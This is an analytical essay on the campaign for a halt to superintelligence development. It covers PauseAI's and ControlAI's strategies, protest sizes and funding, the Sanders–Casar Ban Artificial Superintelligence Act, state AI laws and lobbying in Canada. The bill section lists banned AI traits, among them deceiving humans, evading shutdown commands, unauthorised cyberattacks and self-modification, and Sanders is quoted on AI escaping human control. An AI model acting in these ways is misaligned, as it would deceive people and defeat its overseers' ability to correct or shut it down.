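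It also raises a difficulty for PauseAI, which has too few supporters and often marches with groups that want other things. PauseAI has tried to get more people to write to their representatives through Activoice, which lets a supporter send a personalised email in under a minute. But da Rui and Fournes say that letters impress politicians because people have taken the time to write them. Making a letter easier to send weakens that signal. ControlAI's experience suggests the same, since its British supporters' 10,000 emails brought in at most about ten signatures. By contrast, a single letter from a Tasmanian volunteer was enough for an MP to offer a meeting.

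For recruitment, PauseAI relies on Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign that sent mostly white students to Mississippi to register black voters. McAdam compared the 720 applicants who went with the 239 who withdrew. Both groups believed strongly in the cause, but those who went had more ties to other volunteers and more experience of activism. Da Rui and Fournes conclude that friends recruit people better than advertising does, at least for demanding work, and the study supports this. The finding about experience is less encouraging, because most of PauseAI's early volunteers were new to activism.

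Hahrie Han, a political scientist, compared the more active and less active local branches of national associations. The most active branches mobilised people for single events and also trained members to take responsibility and lead others. PauseAI calls its version "recursive organising", in which each organiser trains new ones so that growth does not depend on hiring. Han's research supports this as a way to build an active membership, but she studied how organisations produce activists, and active branches can still lose political fights.

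These studies support PauseAI's account of how to grow and be noticed. None comes close to showing that such a movement could get rival powers to agree a treaty on a technology they both regard as strategic. To show that, da Rui and Fournes would need cases in which organised voters forced a government to give up a military or economic advantage. They could study the Nuclear Freeze campaign of the early 1980s, which drew far larger crowds than PauseAI has. Ronald Reagan went from denouncing the freeze to negotiating arms reductions with Moscow, though historians disagree about how much the campaign contributed to that change.

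### Whether governments need public pressure

Da Rui and Fournes mention that countries agreed on a moratorium on human cloning without a strong political constituency behind it. They argue that AI is different because companies and governments have so much to gain from continuing. The difference is real, but it also makes their task harder, because it would take more voters to outweigh stronger incentives.

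A commenter raised a more recent counterexample. In 2026 the US executive abruptly banned Fable, an Anthropic model, without any visible public campaign. The commenter suspected that anyone with a contact in the White House had more leverage than a movement. Fournes conceded that governments sometimes act without public pressure, and narrowed his claim to a lasting, internationally coordinated pause. He argued that a new president can undo a predecessor's sudden decision just as quickly, whereas a change in public norms would survive an election.

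This is a good argument, and the history of Biden's order supports it. Trump revoked the order on his first day and lost no obvious support among voters. He might have hesitated if a few million Americans had cared about the reporting rule. But durability only matters once there is a policy to protect, and Fournes says less in the reply about how a movement would get the first agreement signed.

Elections offer some evidence that opposing regulation has become politically riskier. Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million from investors and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, set out to discourage AI regulation before the 2026 midterms. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that, less than three weeks before the vote, the fund disclosed no new donations for the previous quarter, and that funds favouring AI safety had become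 a major force. They also describe an electorate that wants AI regulated. The safety funds spend donors' money on advertising and candidates, so they can benefit from public opinion without anyone organising it. Their rise is therefore stronger evidence that public opinion matters than that PauseAI's method works.

### What PauseAI has built

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, started PauseAI as a Discord server in 2023. In 2025 PauseAI reported more than 600 members, chapters in 13 countries and a grant from the Future of Life Institute that let it advertise four paid jobs. At the end of that year, Fournes became chief executive and Meindertsma joined the board. A small paid team also replaced a leadership group of around twenty, whose decisions had depended partly on who attended meetings.

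By the summer of 2026 PauseAI had groups in more than 15 countries, and around 200 people applied to volunteer each month. It had spent less than $600,000 since it was founded. Da Rui and Fournes report that this paid for two training conferences, an open letter to the head of Google DeepMind that 60 British politicians signed, and briefings for over 40 members of the German Bundestag. Volunteers in France collected pledges on AI safety from candidates in municipal elections.

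This is a lot of activity for the money, and much of it relied on unpaid work. Fournes worked full-time without pay for two years. But almost everything on the list is an output rather than an outcome, and some of it is the lobbying that PauseAI says is mainly other organisations' job. The closest thing to an outcome followed the letter to DeepMind, which complained that the company had broken its safety commitments. Britain's AI Security Institute had not received Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release, but it received Gemini 3 Pro a couple of months after the letter. The letter may have helped, although the timing alone cannot show that.

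The movement is also much too small to be the constituency it describes. PauseAI France, its first self-sustaining chapter, had just over a hundred paying members. PauseAI US is larger in some respects, with over 50 local groups in 25 states. It has held 194 meetings with lawmakers and prompted over 5,000 calls and emails, or about nine per member of Congress if spread evenly. A congressional office can receive more than that in a morning about a popular subject. PauseAI US did this work with three staff and a budget of around $440,000 a year, according to *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*.

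### The marches

On 28 February 2026 more than 300 people marched through London from OpenAI's office to those of Google and Meta. PauseAI (2026) called it the largest protest ever to focus specifically on AI. The marchers demanded that the heads of the leading companies publicly support a pause. PauseAI's UK chapter organised the march with Pull the Plug, a newer group that campaigns on AI's present harms and wants citizens' assemblies to decide how companies develop the technology. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* estimated peak attendance at 300 and reported Pull the Plug's count of 500 for the whole day, including the assembly that followed.

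| When | Where | Size | Organisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | PauseAI's first protest | A handful | PauseAI |
| Summer 2025 | London | A few dozen | PauseAI |
| February 2026 | London | About 300 | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and others |
| July 2026 | San Francisco | About 350 | A broad coalition |
| November 2026 | San Francisco | About 150 | Stop The AI Race |
| November 2026 | London | Hundreds | PauseAI UK |

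PauseAI UK has estimated that its protests double in size about every seven months, and has imagined a march of a million people that forces the prime minister to open negotiations. Taking the estimate literally, a reader commenting on *One year of PauseAI UK* projected 600 marchers by October 2026. At that rate, growing from February's 300 marchers to a million would take almost twelve doublings, so the march would happen around the end of 2032. Many people in AI safety expect superintelligence well before then. The February figure also overstates PauseAI UK's growth, because about half of the crowd were Pull the Plug supporters.

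The trend predicts about 730 people at the London protest in November 2026, but Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reported only "hundreds", which does not settle the matter. In San Francisco, attendance fell. About 350 people marched there in July, according to *San Francisco*, published by the far-left German outlet rf-news. On 14 November, about 150 gathered outside OpenAI to ask Trump and Xi Jinping for a treaty, as Zougla's *Σαν Φρανσίσκο* (2026) reported from an AFP dispatch. The organisers had announced rallies in about 20 cities that day, so the total may have been higher than in July. Still, a few hundred people in a metropolitan area of several million cannot frighten many politicians.

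### Money, and the opening of September 2026

Da Rui and Fournes warned that PauseAI's money would run out in October 2026. They wanted $300,000 a year for PauseAI to survive, about $1 million to grow as planned and about $3.5 million to expand in every area. Soon afterwards, Fournes announced a donation that he expected to fund PauseAI for two more months, until about December. Without further funding, PauseAI would go back to relying on volunteers.

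The movement outlasted October, as the London march shows. But PauseAI had told its British chapter, which held the march, to find its own funding from the middle of the year, so the march is not evidence that the central team's finances had recovered. In late November Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, still described grassroots groups as badly underfunded and thought that new money would be useful within weeks. Gates once founded such a group and is not neutral, but PauseAI's own accounts describe the same shortage.

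Coxon's resignation in September was the kind of opening PauseAI had been preparing for. Fournes told people who work in AI safety to drop everything for a few days to brief journalists and politicians, attend protests and speak out publicly. He admitted that PauseAI was short of capacity. Its fifth condition, the ability to turn an event into political action, was therefore only partly in place.

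Fournes first urged his readers to contact journalists and legislators and offer to explain the technology, which is ControlAI's method. That was probably sensible advice for AI specialists, since politicians suddenly wanted to hear from them. But if expert briefings are the best use of a crisis, the case for building a mass movement beforehand is weaker than da Rui and Fournes suggest. Fournes might have asked for something else, though, if PauseAI had already had tens of thousands of trained members.

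PauseAI has never had enough money to test its theory properly, so its small crowds do not disprove the theory. Fournes says he is more than 80% confident that ten times the resources would produce a "large, aligned and effective movement" in under two years, but he does not say how large. A target number of paying members, or of constituencies with at least ten active volunteers, would let donors check whether he was right.

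PauseAI has thought more carefully about how it could go wrong than many campaigns do. Da Rui and Fournes list five ways the movement could fail, with warning signs for each: it could strengthen the story that China will win, look hostile to technology, be captured, become associated with violence, or take money from better work. They don't list the failure that would refute the theory of change, in which the movement grows as planned and stays peaceful and united, but governments ignore it.

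### Polarisation

American voters do not yet divide by party over a halt, though some critics fear that a public movement would make it one party's cause and guarantee the other's opposition. Shor found large majorities for action in both parties, and Fournes points out that most of the Republican base is already hostile to AI. Bannon and Rice signed the same statement, which also shows that the issue is not firmly tied to either party.

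Politicians may divide over AI sooner than voters do. According to thezvi, Democrats were especially quick to ask for meetings after Coxon resigned. He also thought the growing interest in AI was bad news for Republicans in the midterms. If Democrats campaign against AI companies and Republicans defend Trump's policy, Republican voters may change their minds to match their party. Something similar happened with climate change, which divided Americans much less in 1990 than it does today.

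A movement's behaviour can also repel people. The founders of Stop AI, a more radical group, started it because PauseAI's leaders refused to let them take illegal direct action, according to the PauseAI account in Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its offices after a senior member of Stop AI allegedly renounced nonviolence, assaulted a colleague and tried to buy weapons. Stop AI denounced him and warned the authorities. PauseAI's strictness about lawful protest now looks wise, but the public may not distinguish between groups with such similar names and demands.

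PauseAI has the same trouble with PauseAI US. PauseAI's charter lets the central organisation withdraw the name from a chapter that breaks the rules, but PauseAI US is independent and keeps the name. One reader told da Rui and Fournes that each group's conduct would reflect on the other whatever disclaimers they issued, and that only a change of name would solve this. Other commenters were angry about personal attacks on social media by Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, while a possible donor found much of what she wrote appealing. Her targets are mainly people who work for AI companies or cooperate with them, so the attacks may do more harm among potential allies than among voters.

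### Drift away from extinction

The evidence for drift is stronger. A volunteer director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of the people who join are "much less interested in the extinction risk" than in other dangers or grievances. He said the group keeps its message to politicians and journalists focused on extinction, and returns to that subject when someone raises data centres. His estimate is an impression and may not hold elsewhere, but he had good reason to understate it.

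Supporters who join for reasons other than superintelligence still add to the size of a protest, but a government could satisfy them without limiting superintelligence development. Someone who fears losing her job might stop protesting if she is offered a retraining scheme, and someone who objects to a data centre might stop once the company builds it in another county.

PauseAI itself encourages people to come to the issue through fear of unemployment. One of its 2026 campaigns uses the slogan "AI is not just coming for your job" to start a conversation about extinction. The method is reasonable, since 80% of Shor's respondents expected widespread job losses, but it works only if the conversation gets to extinction. A supporter at the February march complained that PauseAI's speaker never mentioned extinction, and said that the group's messages to British MPs had left it out too.

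The same supporter disputed PauseAI's account of the assembly after the march. Da Rui and Fournes write that people who had come because of present harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord". According to the supporter, the organisers had agreed on that demand beforehand, the people at each table only listed their worries, and extinction appeared on several lists because some participants already believed in it. Both accounts rest on personal memory, but PauseAI should not use the assembly as evidence that contact with the movement changes minds. In November, by contrast, all three marchers whom Yeni Şafak quoted spoke about extinction or loss of control.

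PauseAI's best reply is that an angry public movement will appear with or without it. *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI* estimated about a one-in-three chance that some event within two years would make millions of people willing to protest against AI, and rated mass unemployment or government surveillance a more likely cause than the risk of extinction. If that is right, it helps to have an organisation already in place with a demand that addresses extinction. Fournes adds that political opponents would find it harder to capture a movement built around one precise demand.

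A more pessimistic critic argued that a large, loosely informed movement creates political power that better-organised interests can capture. For example, AI companies might steer the movement towards licensing rules that only they can meet, which would entrench them further. Other readers answered that any attempt at regulation runs this risk, including one negotiated in private. They are right that the risk is no special reason to avoid appealing to the public. But because of it, PauseAI needs members who can tell a real halt from a weak imitation, and a recruit who cares mostly about her job has little reason to learn the difference.

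## Bills and lobbying in Congress and the states

Halt advocates had reasons to lobby Congress after January 2025, even though it cannot negotiate a treaty and can seldom pass a law that the president opposes. Members could go on record about superintelligence before they had to vote on it, and committees could question AI executives in public. A sympathetic member could draft a bill and keep it ready for a better moment. Congress could also refuse to override the AI laws that some states were passing.

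A bill with no chance at first can matter later. In March 2001 Mac Thornberry, a Republican congressman from Texas, introduced a bill to create a national homeland security agency, and Congress ignored it. After the attacks of 11 September, George W. Bush at first resisted creating such a department, but he proposed one in June 2002 and signed the bill establishing it that November. Halt advocates can take some comfort from this precedent, although creating the department took a catastrophe and a change of mind by the president.

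### The lobbying effort

ControlAI has worked in Congress since mid-2025 under its US director, Connor Leahy, who used to run the AI company Conjecture. ControlAI says it has briefed members of Congress and their staff more than 100 times. It has also helped people send over 195,000 messages asking elected officials to support a ban on superintelligence.

The first figure is hard to interpret because it combines members with staff. Congressional staff draft bills and advise on votes, so briefing them is useful, but meeting a junior aide is a much smaller achievement than meeting a senator. Readers also cannot check the American total against a public list of names, as they can for the British parliamentarians who signed ControlAI's statement.

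If all the messages went to Congress, each member would have received about 364 on average. At the rate ControlAI's emails produced signatures in Britain, the messages would have won over about 100 to 195 American politicians, but press reports name only a handful of supporters in Congress for the one bill that would ban superintelligence. This may be partly because sponsoring a bill is a bigger commitment than signing a statement.

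PauseAI US has only three staff but reports 194 meetings, more than ControlAI. Its volunteers visit their own representatives, who have more reason to meet with voters from their districts than with professional advocates. As with ControlAI's figure, the number of meetings measures activity, not results.

As a charity, MIRI can legally do only limited lobbying. Its clearest influence on Congress came through Greg Casar, a Texas congressman who was persuaded by its book and then co-wrote the bill to ban superintelligence.

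The Center for AI Policy opened in Washington in 2023 to lobby for AI safety law, before any of the groups seeking a halt was lobbying Congress at this scale. In April 2024 it published a model bill under which a new federal agency would license the most dangerous systems. The centre did not ask for a halt, but its agency would have resembled the regulator that ControlAI later proposed. In May 2025 its director, Jason Green-Lowe, appealed for donations and warned that the centre would otherwise have to close within about a month. It ran out of money that year.

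Green-Lowe argued that donors in AI safety paid for too much policy research and too little advocacy. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the centre's fate partly supports him. It ran out of money while congressional offices were still willing to meet with it, so nobody learned whether more years of lobbying would have produced a law. ControlAI started lobbying Congress at about the time the centre was collapsing, and had to form many of the same relationships itself.

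### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit

On 3 September 2026, Casar and Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, announced forthcoming legislation to ban artificial superintelligence (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Axios described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban (*Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). He introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day (The Standard, *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, 2026).

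The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, applied the term to a system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. That definition might have outlawed a product that was about to go on sale. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day of the announcement, and Axios reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, thought it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that is about as capable as people.

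By the time they introduced the bill, Sanders and Casar had set a higher threshold for superintelligence. Their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines it as an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains" or that could destroy or disempower humanity, "including by overthrowing the federal government". "Most domains" is still a lower standard than the "nearly all cognitive tasks" in the usual definition. The second criterion requires no comparison with people, so it could cover a system that was good at little except cyberwarfare.

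Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) reports that the bill would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligence. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* (2026) adds that owning or funding it would also be prohibited. The funding ban would apply to investors, who might otherwise pay for the work and leave the legal risk to the laboratory.

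The ban also covers systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", meaning certain capabilities, whereas ControlAI's British bill uses "precursor" to refer to resources and inputs. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the abilities to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans and modify the system's own functions. HK01 also mentions evading shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more advanced AI without human input. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Casar told reporters that this last item was critical.

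Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objected that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The objection is largely right. The sponsors say in their press release that AI models can already hack into computers, create new viruses and automate research into smarter AI. Any chatbot that can write a convincing lie also arguably has the capacity to deceive humans. The bill's effect on existing AI would depend largely on how strictly officials read these terms and whether companies could remove a capability well enough to satisfy them.

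A halt advocate might welcome the prohibitions that Reason dislikes. *A Narrow Path* contains similar ones, because a government that waited until superintelligence existed might act too late. But the bill's title mentions only superintelligence, so some members of Congress could vote for it thinking it applied only to future systems, and later find that it had taken a current one off the market.

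### The pause and the new department

The bill combines the permanent ban with a temporary pause, and follows the pause with a licensing system.

| Part of the bill | What it covers | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Superintelligence and systems with precursor characteristics | Permanently |
| Pause | Training, modifying or fine-tuning advanced AI; deploying advanced AI that is not yet public | Until the new department has its full staff and has made its safety rules |
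| Licensing | Developing, distributing and deploying advanced AI after the pause | Permanently |

The House bill generally defines an advanced system as one whose training took at least 10²⁵ operations, the same threshold as ControlAI's proposed licences and PauseAI's proposed halt. The public could keep using models that were already available, but their makers could not alter them. Read literally, the bill would stop a company from retraining a model to remove a dangerous flaw found after release.

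The Department of Artificial Intelligence would have a seat in the cabinet and a board of scientific advisers. Companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get final approval before deploying it. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it, according to Tom's Guide. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that someone built anyway.

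When the pause ends would depend on officials the president chooses. A president who left posts empty would prolong the pause, because the department could not reach full staffing. But the president would also appoint the secretary, who would adjust the computing threshold every year. A secretary who disliked the law could quickly write permissive rules or raise the threshold above anything the companies planned to train. Even if Congress enacted the bill, it would therefore give halt advocates much less under a hostile president than its wording suggests.

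The pause could last for years under a friendly president. The Department of Homeland Security opened about three months after Bush signed the law creating it, but it absorbed 22 existing agencies and offices. A department for AI would have far less to absorb and would have to recruit people whom the laboratories pay extremely well.

### Penalties and other countries

Company decision-makers and individuals acting outside any company could go to prison for up to 20 years for recklessly breaking certain provisions. HK01 reports that other employees could face a ten-year ban from the industry. A company could lose its right to operate and forfeit its assets, and the government could dissolve it. The sponsors call this the "corporate death penalty" and compare the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

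The word "recklessly" is important because developers cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do. In criminal law, recklessness usually means knowingly taking a serious risk, so a prosecutor would not have to prove that an executive meant to build superintelligence. That would be nearly impossible to prove if the executive had called the project something else.

The bill would make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban through international agreements, cooperation with allies, and measures such as export controls. The new department would work on this with the State Department. Even if the bill passed, Congress could not make a president pursue the policy.

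The domestic ban and pause would take effect without an international agreement. Casar acknowledged in Roll Call that some people, including some in the tech industry, opposed a mandatory domestic pause without one. PauseAI has conceded that much the same objection applies to any long pause. ControlAI faces a more awkward choice, because it favours a unilateral ban on superintelligence but not the unilateral closure of data centres. A halt to all training above 10²⁵ operations would leave data centres open but prevent much of the work companies built them to do.

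### Who wrote the bill and who supports it

ControlAI wrote Sobel's bill in Britain, but in their press release the American sponsors credited no outside group with drafting theirs. The American bill's ban on self-improving AI resembles a proposal in *A Narrow Path*, and its computing threshold matches ControlAI's, but both ideas are common in AI policy. The only documented influence of halt advocates on the bill is that one of them changed Casar's mind.

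In October 2025, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office published a report warning that AI could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs (Gioino, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, 2026). In March 2026 he introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). His office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, justified the bill by citing both the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in AI training and statements by the heads of AI companies that they would like to slow down. That summer he also proposed paying every American $1,000 a year from a government stake in AI companies.

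The superintelligence ban is the latest part of a campaign that is also about jobs, wealth and the power of large companies. Halt advocates have gained a famous ally, but he wants several things outside their cause, including the data-centre moratorium, which ControlAI declines to support.

Some of the bill's endorsements come from people who work at AI companies. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, backed it because superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, said the current path would most likely end in "an existential catastrophe for humanity". The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quoted both men but described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker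 rules.

The bill's support in Congress comes from the progressive wing of the Democratic Party. Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, another original House sponsor, is also a Democrat. Sanders caucuses with the Democrats in the Senate. Press reports of the bill name no Republican sponsor, although voters in both parties want the government to act on AI.

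Sanders may struggle to find a Republican senator to support his bill. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign strategist, runs the Alliance for Secure AI, which warns about many of the same dangers. Three weeks before Sanders introduced the bill, Steinhauser called on Trump and Xi Jinping to reach an "enforceable, verifiable" agreement on AI. He praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously, but said that "a more measured approach is necessary". If he will not endorse the ban, a Republican senator with no particular interest in AI is unlikely to.

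Republicans have supported weaker measures than a ban. The Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would require the Secretary of Energy to set up a programme to evaluate advanced AI. In September 2026 ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up work on pending AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. If Congress passes anything soon, it will probably be closer to these proposals than to a ban. A testing programme could help enforce a halt later, but it could also let members feel that they had dealt with the problem.

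### The midterm elections

Sanders and Casar wanted their bill to be a top priority if Democrats won back Congress. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Democrats win the US House and Senate* (Colvin, Jalonick and Weissert 2026). Early the next morning, Democrats held 54 Senate seats to the Republicans' 44, with two races undecided, according to Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026).

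Democrats won this majority on issues other than superintelligence. In The Straits Times' *Democrats seize Congress in sweeping midterm repudiation of Trump*, Reuters attributed the result to the war with Iran, the cost of living and anger at how Trump was running the country. Democrats had campaigned on affordability and corruption. St. George (2026), in *Washington faces new reality after Democratic wave victory*, also named prices, Iran and corruption as the main factors. A new Democratic senator from Kansas or South Carolina therefore has no reason to think that her constituents elected her to ban an AI system.

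Ansari posted the next day that a pause, regulation of the industry and a ban on superintelligence should top the Democratic agenda "on day 1". Her party's leaders talked more about corruption and the cost of living, and Schumer, who leads the Senate Democrats, promised that "relief is on the way".

The election result still changes the bill's prospects, mainly through the committees. The outgoing Senate sent S. 5493 to the Commerce Committee, and the House sent H.R. 10538 to its Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Neither bill has become law, and the Senate version had not advanced by early December. Both will expire when this Congress ends in January, and Sanders plans to reintroduce his bill then.

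From then on Democrats will decide which bills get votes and which executives have to testify. Robert Garcia, a California Democrat, will probably chair the House committee that received Casar's bill. On election night he summed up his plans as "Lawyer up", warning Trump's circle that he meant to investigate. An AI bill would have to compete with those investigations for the committee's time.

Sanders expects to chair the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions. As chair, he could call hearings, but he would control his own bill only if the Senate referred the new version to that committee. Because the committee handles labor, a hearing there could easily stay on AI's effect on jobs, as Sam Altman's answer to a senator once did.

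A simple majority would not be enough to pass the bill, because the Senate normally needs 60 votes to end debate. Even if every Democrat supported this proposal from the party's left, 54 Democrats would need six Republicans to join them, and 56 would need four. If the bill passed, Trump could veto it, and after the election he reminded Congress of his "total veto power".

On 2 December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency". Only the president can formally declare one, as Gioino pointed out, and no vote followed the speech. Sanders mentioned jobs, privacy, children, democracy and recent failures of computer systems, but said he was most concerned about the future of the human race. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) quoted him on the possibility of AI escaping human control and threatening humanity's existence. Few senators have ever said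 this so plainly on the Senate floor, so halt advocates now have the position they wanted on record, and they may get their hearings in 2027.

### The fight over state laws

The states offered halt advocates a venue with power over the laboratories. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, which stopped new nuclear reactors with a 1976 law. A California law against training superintelligence would obstruct them at least as directly as any law the British Parliament could pass. Federal preemption, which overrides or blocks state law, could rule out such a ban before any state had tried one.

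In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Governors and attorneys general from both parties objected. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (2025) recounts that on 20 November congressional Republicans began a last-minute attempt to add preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. LawAI, an institute that studies AI law, also examined a common compromise, in which Congress overrides state laws aimed at AI but spares "generally applicable" ones. It warned that nobody might know which laws that phrase protected until courts ruled on it, which could take years. Until then, a state that wanted to restrict frontier training would have to write its law without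 knowing whether it was valid.

After Congress left preemption of state AI laws out of the defence bill, Trump signed an executive order in December. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. It could discourage states from legislating, but only Congress or a court could override a state law. Preemption returned to Congress in June 2026 in a draft federal framework.

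Halt advocates were minor participants in all this. ControlAI opposes deregulating AI development, which puts it on the states' side, but the messages it reports helping Americans send asked for a ban on superintelligence. PauseAI US had local volunteers who were used to calling Congress, but a small group's calls cannot have decided a 99 to 1 vote. The governors and attorneys general had their own laws to protect, and many of their supporters were worried about children or musicians' voices and had never thought about superintelligence.

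The new Congress will probably do more to protect state laws than to advance a ban on superintelligence. A ban needs a majority in the House, 60 votes in the Senate and a president's signature, but either chamber alone can block federal preemption of state laws. One danger for halt advocates is that Democrats will accept preemption in exchange for modest federal safety rules. Congress could then claim to have regulated AI, and no state could go further.

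### What the state laws require

None of the state laws that survived these attacks would halt AI development. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and report on their new models. They must also tell the state about serious safety incidents, and may not punish employees who raise safety concerns. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

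The company writes the plan itself, so it can give itself permission to train a model that might escape human control. The law punishes a company for hiding what it does or for departing from its plan, so an honest company can comply while building superintelligence as fast as it can.

New York's legislature came closer to a prohibition. The version of the RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it that December, and the final law, which takes effect in January 2027, resembles California's. Illinois's SB 315 adds outside auditors, who can find that a company has broken its own safety plan but cannot order it to stop training.

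Stronger rules had already proved difficult to enact in California, where Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely and barred them from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Biden was still president then, so the White House's later hostility to AI regulation does not explain why states settled for disclosure. The industry lobbied hard against the bill, and Newsom had reason to listen because the state's budget depends heavily on taxes from technology companies.

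The weaker laws still have some value for halt advocates. Incident reports and protected whistleblowers can provide evidence that persuades a later legislature to do more. A state could also turn a duty to report into a duty to get permission more easily than it could build a licensing system from nothing, though no state has yet made that change.

### The data-centre votes

Local voters were more willing than state legislators to restrict what AI companies do. In the November elections they passed most of the data centre measures, though counts differ. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres passed. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) cites a different count, with about 45 measures in total and about 33 restrictive ones passed. The two may have disagreed about which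 measures were restrictive.

Sanders cited the higher figure in his December speech as evidence that Congress should act on AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. He also cited a poll in which 70% of Americans opposed data centres in their own communities. But Landes reported that the main concerns behind the votes were electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. A town can reject a data centre for these reasons even if its residents want AI to advance faster.

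The places that voted were also unusual. A measure usually reaches the ballot because local opponents have already organised, so a high success rate in 47 communities is weak evidence about the thousands that held no vote. The measures also would not slow AI much by themselves, because a company that loses a site in one county can look for another.

The administration has also responded to these complaints with its Ratepayer Protection Pledge, in which companies made voluntary commitments on power supply, infrastructure costs and investment in the communities where they build. If the companies keep these commitments, many of the people who voted against data centres will have less to object to. The pledge does not address superintelligence or limit what companies can train in the data centres.

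A Politico poll is better evidence of concern about extinction. About two-thirds of Americans surveyed said there was at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Halt advocates could put a halt on a state ballot to test whether people who see this risk would vote for one. California lets citizens propose laws directly, and a campaign there would have to explain the drawbacks of a halt as well as the harm it might prevent.

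## Other countries and international forums

Trump can veto bills passed by Congress but not laws passed by foreign parliaments. Whether other countries could start an international halt depends on what counts as starting one. They might only put superintelligence on the international agenda, or they might put enough pressure on the United States and China to change what those governments do. Most ambitiously, they might sustain a halt that neither country joins.

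### Briefings and hearings in Canada

Outside Britain, ControlAI has had its best results in Canada, where Samuel Buteau, who used to research AI safety with Yoshua Bengio in Montreal, has done most of the work. He first met a Canadian lawmaker for ControlAI in July 2025. In *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, posted under the name Ishual (2026), he reported that he had since briefed more than 135 lawmakers for at least half an hour each. That is about 30% of the Canadian Parliament, a much larger share than ControlAI has met in Britain.

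Canadian supporters also sign a stronger statement than the British one, which asks for binding regulation. In Canada, ControlAI asks the government to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence, which it defines in essentially the same way as Sobel's kill-switch amendment. The campaign went public in June 2026, days before the government released its national AI strategy. More than 30 MPs and senators supported it, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*, and by late November Buteau put the number at over 40.

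These totals probably overstate how many lawmakers have signed individually. ControlAI's list in early June had 13 names, and one of them, Martin Champoux, had signed "on behalf of the MPs of Bloc Québécois". The Bloc won 22 seats in the 2025 election, so ControlAI probably counted all of them to reach a total above 30. If it still does, only about 20 supporters have signed for themselves. That is about 15% of the lawmakers Buteau has briefed, compared with nearly half in Britain. The most likely reason for the gap is that the Canadians have to endorse a prohibition. A whole party's support is still valuable, and the individual signatories include three former ministers, Judy Sgro, Jonathan Wilkinson and Steven Guilbeault.

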